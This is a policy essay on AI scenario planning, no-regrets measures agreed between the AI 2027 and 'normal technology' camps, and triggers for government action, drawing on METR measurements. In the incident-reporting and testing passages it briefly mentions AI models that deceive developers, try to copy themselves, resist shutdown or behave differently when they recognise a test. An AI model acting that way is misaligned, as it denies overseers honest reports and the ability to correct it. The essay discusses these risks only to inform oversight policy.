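Authors also choose which questions to build their scenarios on, and this shapes which dangers a government sees. Human control of AI is one of CIGI's three variables but not one of Sullivan and Feldman's three questions. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control within several worlds, and they suggest that once superintelligence is clearly within reach, planners could add a question about whether it would be beneficial or dangerous. By then a government might have little time to prepare. Pavel and colleagues mostly interviewed AI experts and acknowledge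 that their scenarios may share those experts' blind spots. No accepted standard exists for checking such choices. A literature review cited by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) found that foresight about technology still lacks standard frameworks and often depends on what is practical.

The most serious objection is that little evidence shows scenarios improve decisions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players explore possible AI futures. They found that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. They also believe the game helped players understand how complex AI governance is. But they ran the games themselves and had no comparison group. A game's results also depend partly on its rules, so if the designers expect races to be dangerous, races in the game will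 probably be dangerous.

Supporters of scenario planning can point to some accurate predictions. According to AI 2027, a less elaborate scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 correctly anticipated the rise of chatbots, broad American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. That is impressive for one forecaster, but his co-authors selected the examples, and a good prediction doesn't show that anyone made a better decision because of it. A fairer test would randomly assign officials to either an exercise or a written briefing on the same subject. Both groups would later plan a response to an unfamiliar crisis, and judges would compare the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

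### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

Planners can partly remedy some of these weaknesses by pairing each scenario with questions that forecasters can answer, as Tetlock and the foresight researcher Peter Scoblic proposed in 2020. Planners would write the scenarios, choose events that are more likely in one than in another, and ask forecasters about those events. The forecasts would show which future was becoming more likely, so planners could compare the scenarios on evidence rather than vividness.

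Sullivan and Feldman's second question is whether copying is easy or hard. Suppose an official gives the two answers equal odds. Suppose also that forecasters see an 80% chance that an open model will match the best American model within six months of its release if copying is easy, and a 30% chance if it is hard. If an open model did match it in that time, the official's estimate for easy copying would rise from 50% to 73%, because 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15) = 0.73. If none did, the estimate would fall to 22%.

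Haigh estimates that open models lag by four to six months, which suggests that AI is easy to copy. But Sullivan and Feldman note that a model may be easy to copy even when the chips, data centres and skilled people behind it are not, so planners would also need to ask about hardware.

Good questions are hard to choose. In January 2026, Sullivan and Feldman wrote that bounded and jagged AI might do very well at mathematics or coding while struggling with judgement, so that autumn's mathematical proofs fit both answers to their first question. A question about open-ended research would better distinguish the two futures. In an article by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, SRI's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud wished that organisers had pushed speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones.

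Precise claims also let planners discard scenarios that have failed. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* offers five scenarios, ranging from a plateau to an intelligence explosion. In the plateau scenario, models still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks in 2026, and a shortage of data limits progress. It is now 2026, and AI's recent mathematical results fit that scenario badly. AI progress could still level off later, but CFG would have to revise its account of how that happens.

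This remedy works best for futures that arrive gradually. A secret breakthrough or an AGI coup might produce no measurable sign until it was too late to respond, so planners would have to prepare for those without updated estimates of their likelihood. For gradual changes, an agency could record its officials' estimates for several years and check whether those who had trained with scenarios noticed the changes sooner than their colleagues.

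## Which measures suit both views, and what should trigger a change of course?

Some measures are worth taking whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or superintelligence is close. The best-known writers on each side have jointly drawn up a list of them. These measures are fairly mild, so a government that adopts them should also decide in advance what evidence would lead it to go further.

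### What the two sides agreed

In July 2025, people from both sides met at a CSET workshop and looked for strong disagreements about the next few years, but found none. In November, they published eleven points of agreement in Asterisk, under the title *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team wrote it with Narayanan and Kapoor, and with Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together.

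Much of the agreement depends on what both sides call "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that automating one part of research will mostly move the bottleneck to another part, and that industries will hand over tasks to AI gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in return that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years.

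The group also thought AI might outscore human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every benchmark the leading companies were then reporting. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

Two of their shared predictions now look doubtful. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the AI 2027 team only narrowly agreed, with median dates of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. A year later, the AI Futures Project thinks AI may well beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by October 2026 an OpenAI model was solving open mathematics problems.

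The policies they agreed on have lasted better, because they don't depend on a date:

- Fund research on alignment, which means training AI to behave as people intend, but also build controls that work if alignment fails.
- Don't let today's AI control critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Require developers to disclose their safety measures, let independent auditors test models during and after training, and protect whistleblowers.
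- Build enough technical expertise in government to follow what the industry is doing.
- Let useful AI spread through the economy, without forcing it into everything.
- Watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret.

The two sides did not settle what limits the pace of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI 2027 team expects automated research to speed up progress dramatically. The two sides also disagree about how much safety depends on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as one useful safeguard among several, but the AI 2027 team expects the other safeguards to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

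### From "no regrets" to five pillars

The Federation of American Scientists drew up a similar list after its September 2025 meeting at the Capitol, calling for "no-regrets" actions that would be useful even without a confident forecast of when AGI will arrive. Its May 2026 report proposes a larger programme, with government capacity as the foundation for five "pillars".

| September 2025 option | Place in the May 2026 programme |
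|---|---|
| Define advanced AI by what it can do, and choose signposts | Pillar 1, testing and early warning |
| Build government capacity to test AI and set safety standards for high-risk uses | Foundation and pillars 1 and 3 |
| Run war games and write contingency plans | Pillars 3 and 5 |
| Share information with AI companies | Foundation, with incident reporting in pillars 2 and 3 |
| Create a coordination hub, modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center | Foundation, which leaves open where the work should sit |
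| Coordinate with allies | Foundation |
| Not on the list | Pillar 2, controls on chips, model weights and dangerous abilities |

| Not on the list | Pillar 4, giving defenders better tools before attackers get them |
| Not on the list | Pillar 5, stronger cyber and public-health defences |

Most of the September options help officials learn, plan and talk to one another. The May additions would also restrict what companies can build, sell or release. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the value of these additions depends on which view of AI is right. The two views differ on chip controls, for example.

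Pillar 4 includes a possible compromise on access to powerful models. Governments and developers would spread low-risk defensive tools widely, manage access to riskier ones, and by default limit the most dangerous abilities to trusted defenders. Restrictions would come up for review at set dates. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have good tools, and people who fear superintelligence want fewer people to have dangerous ones, so each side would get part of what it wants. A lot depends on who counts as a trusted defender, since a small hospital may need protection as much as a bank but have no one qualified to use the tools.

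### Three measures under each view

If AI is a normal technology, government testing would mostly help buyers. An army or health service needs to know whether a product works reliably when its own staff use it, and benchmark scores don't show that. If superintelligence is near, the same testers would look for dangerous abilities and for signs that AI is taking over AI research, which would require access to companies' unreleased models. In either case, officials could check companies' claims about AI without relying entirely on those companies. The Federation also proposes a reserve of outside experts with security clearances and contracts already in place, because ordinary federal hiring is too slow for a crisis. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and this problem grows as they improve.

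Under the normal technology view, incident reporting would help organisations learn from one another's failures and near misses. Under the superintelligence view, the most valuable reports would describe models that deceived their developers, tried to copy themselves or resisted shutdown. Reporting rules must cover tests as well as products, because the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test. Companies will report more if they don't fear punishment, so the Federation suggests secure channels for reporting to the government. But the joint essay calls for news of safety incidents to reach the public quickly, and a confidential channel could prevent that.

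Stronger defences are the easiest measure to justify. Backups, divided networks and recovery plans limit the damage from any cyberattack. Disease surveillance, outbreak response and screening of orders for synthetic DNA help against accidents and terrorism, and the first two also help against natural outbreaks. The Federation cites estimates that the NotPetya malware cost over $10 billion and that COVID-19 cost the world economy over $10 trillion. Whatever one's view of AI, a public-health programme costing $10 billion a year would therefore pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of another such pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point. If superintelligence is near, these defences would give governments more time and limit the harm done by weaker systems, but they probably wouldn't stop an AI that could invent new attacks faster than people could respond.

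### Too weak, or too expensive?

A list that both sides accept leaves out whatever either side opposes. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 may think limits on automated AI research matter more than everything on the list combined, but the other side's opposition keeps them off it. Agreement therefore shows that a measure is cheap or broadly useful, but not that the whole list is enough. Sarma and colleagues admit that on the shortest timelines most of the forecasting work they propose would not matter, because AI would overtake it. The Federation warns of "dashboard theater", in which officials track indicators that never lead to action.

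"No regrets" also understates the drawbacks of these measures if superintelligence is distant. Engineers who test models for the government can't spend that time fixing its old computer systems, and a company that spends months on audits may release a useful product late. Officials who publicly prepare for a crisis that doesn't come may find it harder to get money to prepare for the next one. "Low regret" would be more accurate, and governments that used the term would have to estimate these drawbacks. Testing laboratories and better backups would still easily qualify as low regret.

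The joint essay supports promoting the spread of AI, but doing so carries a risk on both views. Participants at the Federation's meeting warned that adoption can increase exposure to misuse and loss of control. A government that encourages hospitals and power companies to use AI gives them better tools, but also more systems that can fail or that attackers can take over.

### How much each policy depends on timing

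Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timeline. The first group includes building technical expertise, testing, tracking trends and international forums. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense only if it is not. Governments should state such assumptions openly so that someone can check them later.

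They also match each area of policy to a different kind of evidence.

| Policy area | When to act | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model first shows a dangerous ability | It can do harm before anyone sells it |
| Research, computing and skills | Continuously | Stopping and restarting wastes years of investment |
| Jobs and training | When employment, wages or productivity change | Governments can measure the effects and adjust |

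An important exception to the advice on jobs is that a government should pass the laws and build the systems for extra unemployment benefits early, even if it never uses them. That work takes years, though the government can wait for evidence before paying the benefits. If AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, retraining might not help, because comparable jobs might not appear in time.

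### How to build a trigger

A trigger is an observable event, specified in advance, that starts a review or a prepared response. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers but warn against automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to challenge it for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a threshold means once AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. A sensible trigger therefore requires an official to make a decision but lets the official choose the response.

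Here is how a government worried about freely downloadable hacking models might build one, with illustrative numbers:

1. **Choose an indicator.** It could use Zero Energy, the hardened test network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in all 12 attempts.
2. **Fix a level.** The trigger fires when any open model succeeds in at least three of 12 attempts. A lower level would give more warning but also more false alarms.
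3. **Prepare the response.** Officials draft an order requiring power, water and hospital operators to fix critical flaws within 24 hours, and set aside staff and money to help them.
4. **Name who decides.** One official has three days to issue the order or publish the reasons for not doing so.

Astra's success already provides some warning. If open models trail the leaders by four to six months, one could pass the test between about April and June 2027.

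Governments are most likely to neglect the last step. After AI agents carried out several hacking attacks this year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. No official can settle such a dispute when a slowdown depends on everyone's consent. The Federation's report also leaves open which indicators should lead to action and who should validate the results.

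### Has AI completed a multi-week project alone?

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make planners reconsider longer timelines. One is AI completing multi-week software projects without human help. The usual measure of this ability is METR's "time horizon", which rates tasks by how long they take human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

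*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March 2026, put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the top of that range is short of a two-week project, which takes a person about 80 working hours. But Cotra, who works at METR, also noted that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run) and had adapted a huge game to run on a different system. Those jobs would take people many weeks or months. Judged by those projects, AI had already met the condition when RAND published it the same month.

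The jobs in Cotra's examples had very precise specifications, which most real projects lack. METR tested some vaguer work in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

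Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

METR's measure is also unreliable for tasks this long. Of the 19 tasks in its collection that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, leaving few that could distinguish between stronger models. METR (2026) acknowledged this shortage in January and has since added much longer tasks, but measurement is still difficult, as the title of its November report indicates: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *On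 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal multiples of human time are not equal increases in difficulty for AI. Moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

AI has therefore met RAND's condition for well-specified projects, but there is no good evidence that it has met it for ordinary ones. A government that wanted a clear answer would have to add a success rate to the condition and say who writes the specification. It might require 80% success on projects that real clients had described for human programmers.

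### Has AI automated half of AI research?

RAND's other example is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. No company has published this figure. The closest evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR found that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

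A speed-up can't be converted directly into a share of work. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of research and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s*)

Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up would then mean that AI had taken over about 41% of the work, close to RAND's threshold. But if AI instead helped people do every task 1.7 times as fast, the automated share would be zero. METR found that human researchers were still in control and that much of the speed-up came from using AI as an assistant, so the true share is probably below 41%. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

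Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Progress hasn't sped up nearly that much. The staff may be overestimating, as programmers did in METR's 2025 trial, or they may be producing code faster than the company can run experiments.

In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra says Anthropic appears to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The growth rate of capabilities may therefore be a better trigger than RAND's percentage, since outsiders can estimate it from test scores without deciding what counts as "substantially automated".

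### Is AI spreading quickly through the economy?

In March 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that AI tools had made some workers more productive, but that statistics did not yet show an effect on the whole economy. This finding is consistent with slow diffusion, though it predates the autumn's models.

To detect faster diffusion, they would watch how much workers at different skill levels gain, whether companies move beyond pilot projects, and whether productivity rises across the economy. The Federation of American Scientists would also track how much each industry uses AI and how that affects employment. It also lists data-centre construction, but that shows how much AI use companies expect, not how much there is now.

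If AI were the main cause of a sudden fall in office jobs, it would be spreading faster than the normal technology view predicts. But companies might instead have cut jobs because they had hired too many people or faced higher interest rates. A stronger test would compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times and check whether those that hired fewer people still produced as much.

### Which readings would count against each view?

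An indicator helps to choose between the two views only if they predict different results for it. Both sides expected AI to master most existing benchmarks, so another record score is not a reason to favor either view.

| Indicator | Against the normal technology view | Against the superintelligence view | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research | Keeps rising sharply through 2027 as AI runs whole projects | Levels off although AI does more of the work | About twice the old pace at Anthropic |
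| Open-ended research | Experts start using tests that AI designs | Several new generations of models still produce nothing useful | METR's staff found none useful |
| Length of real tasks | Catches up with benchmarks | Falls further behind | Falling behind, according to Naam |
| US productivity | Rises sharply within a year or two | Weak growth says little | No effect visible in statistics as of March 2026 |

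Weak productivity growth is poor evidence against the superintelligence view because AI 2027 predicts that the decisive changes will happen inside AI companies. A wave of office layoffs would do little to support that view, since AI could replace clerks without being able to improve itself. But it would show that institutions had adapted faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

The acceleration at Anthropic fits AI 2027 better, while the weak results on open-ended work fit the normal technology view. If research keeps getting faster while AI's judgement stays poor, both sides will have to explain why, since AI 2027 assumes that automated researchers will learn to choose good experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

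### Can a trigger fire in time?

A trigger is useful only if it leaves a government enough time to measure the change, decide what to do and act. METR's investigation alone took 11 weeks, and most of the SAFE AI Act would need 18 months to take effect. If capabilities keep growing at 1.9 times the old rate, companies will make as much progress in those 18 months as they would have made in about 34 months at the old rate. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

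Governments could get more warning by setting triggers at lower levels, but this would cause more false alarms. They can limit the harm from false alarms by making the early responses small and reversible. For example, a 1.5-fold speed-up in AI research might start monthly reporting to the government, while a fivefold speed-up might start a review of whether to pause the research. Governments should prepare for the review before the first trigger fires, because a fast takeoff might leave only weeks between the two triggers.

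Outsiders can't see the most important indicators. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with its Mythos model. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models, which it could do because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic then redacted the analysis of what might slow progress, so readers can see METR's conclusion that no significant bottleneck was visible but can't check the reasoning. The study also covered only one company.

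A company that finds its research accelerating has little reason to announce it, because the news could help rivals and attract regulators. If an official trigger depends on the share of research that AI does, the company will also be tempted to define "research" in a way that keeps the share low. Sarma and colleagues call this a collective action problem and suggest that companies adopt common measures together, perhaps with the government's help. Six companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors could collect such measures if the companies give them access to internal models and let them report to officials.

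Whistleblowers might provide the fastest warning, and both sides of the joint essay want stronger protection for them. But employees can report only what they notice, and officials will still need independent testers to confirm the warning.
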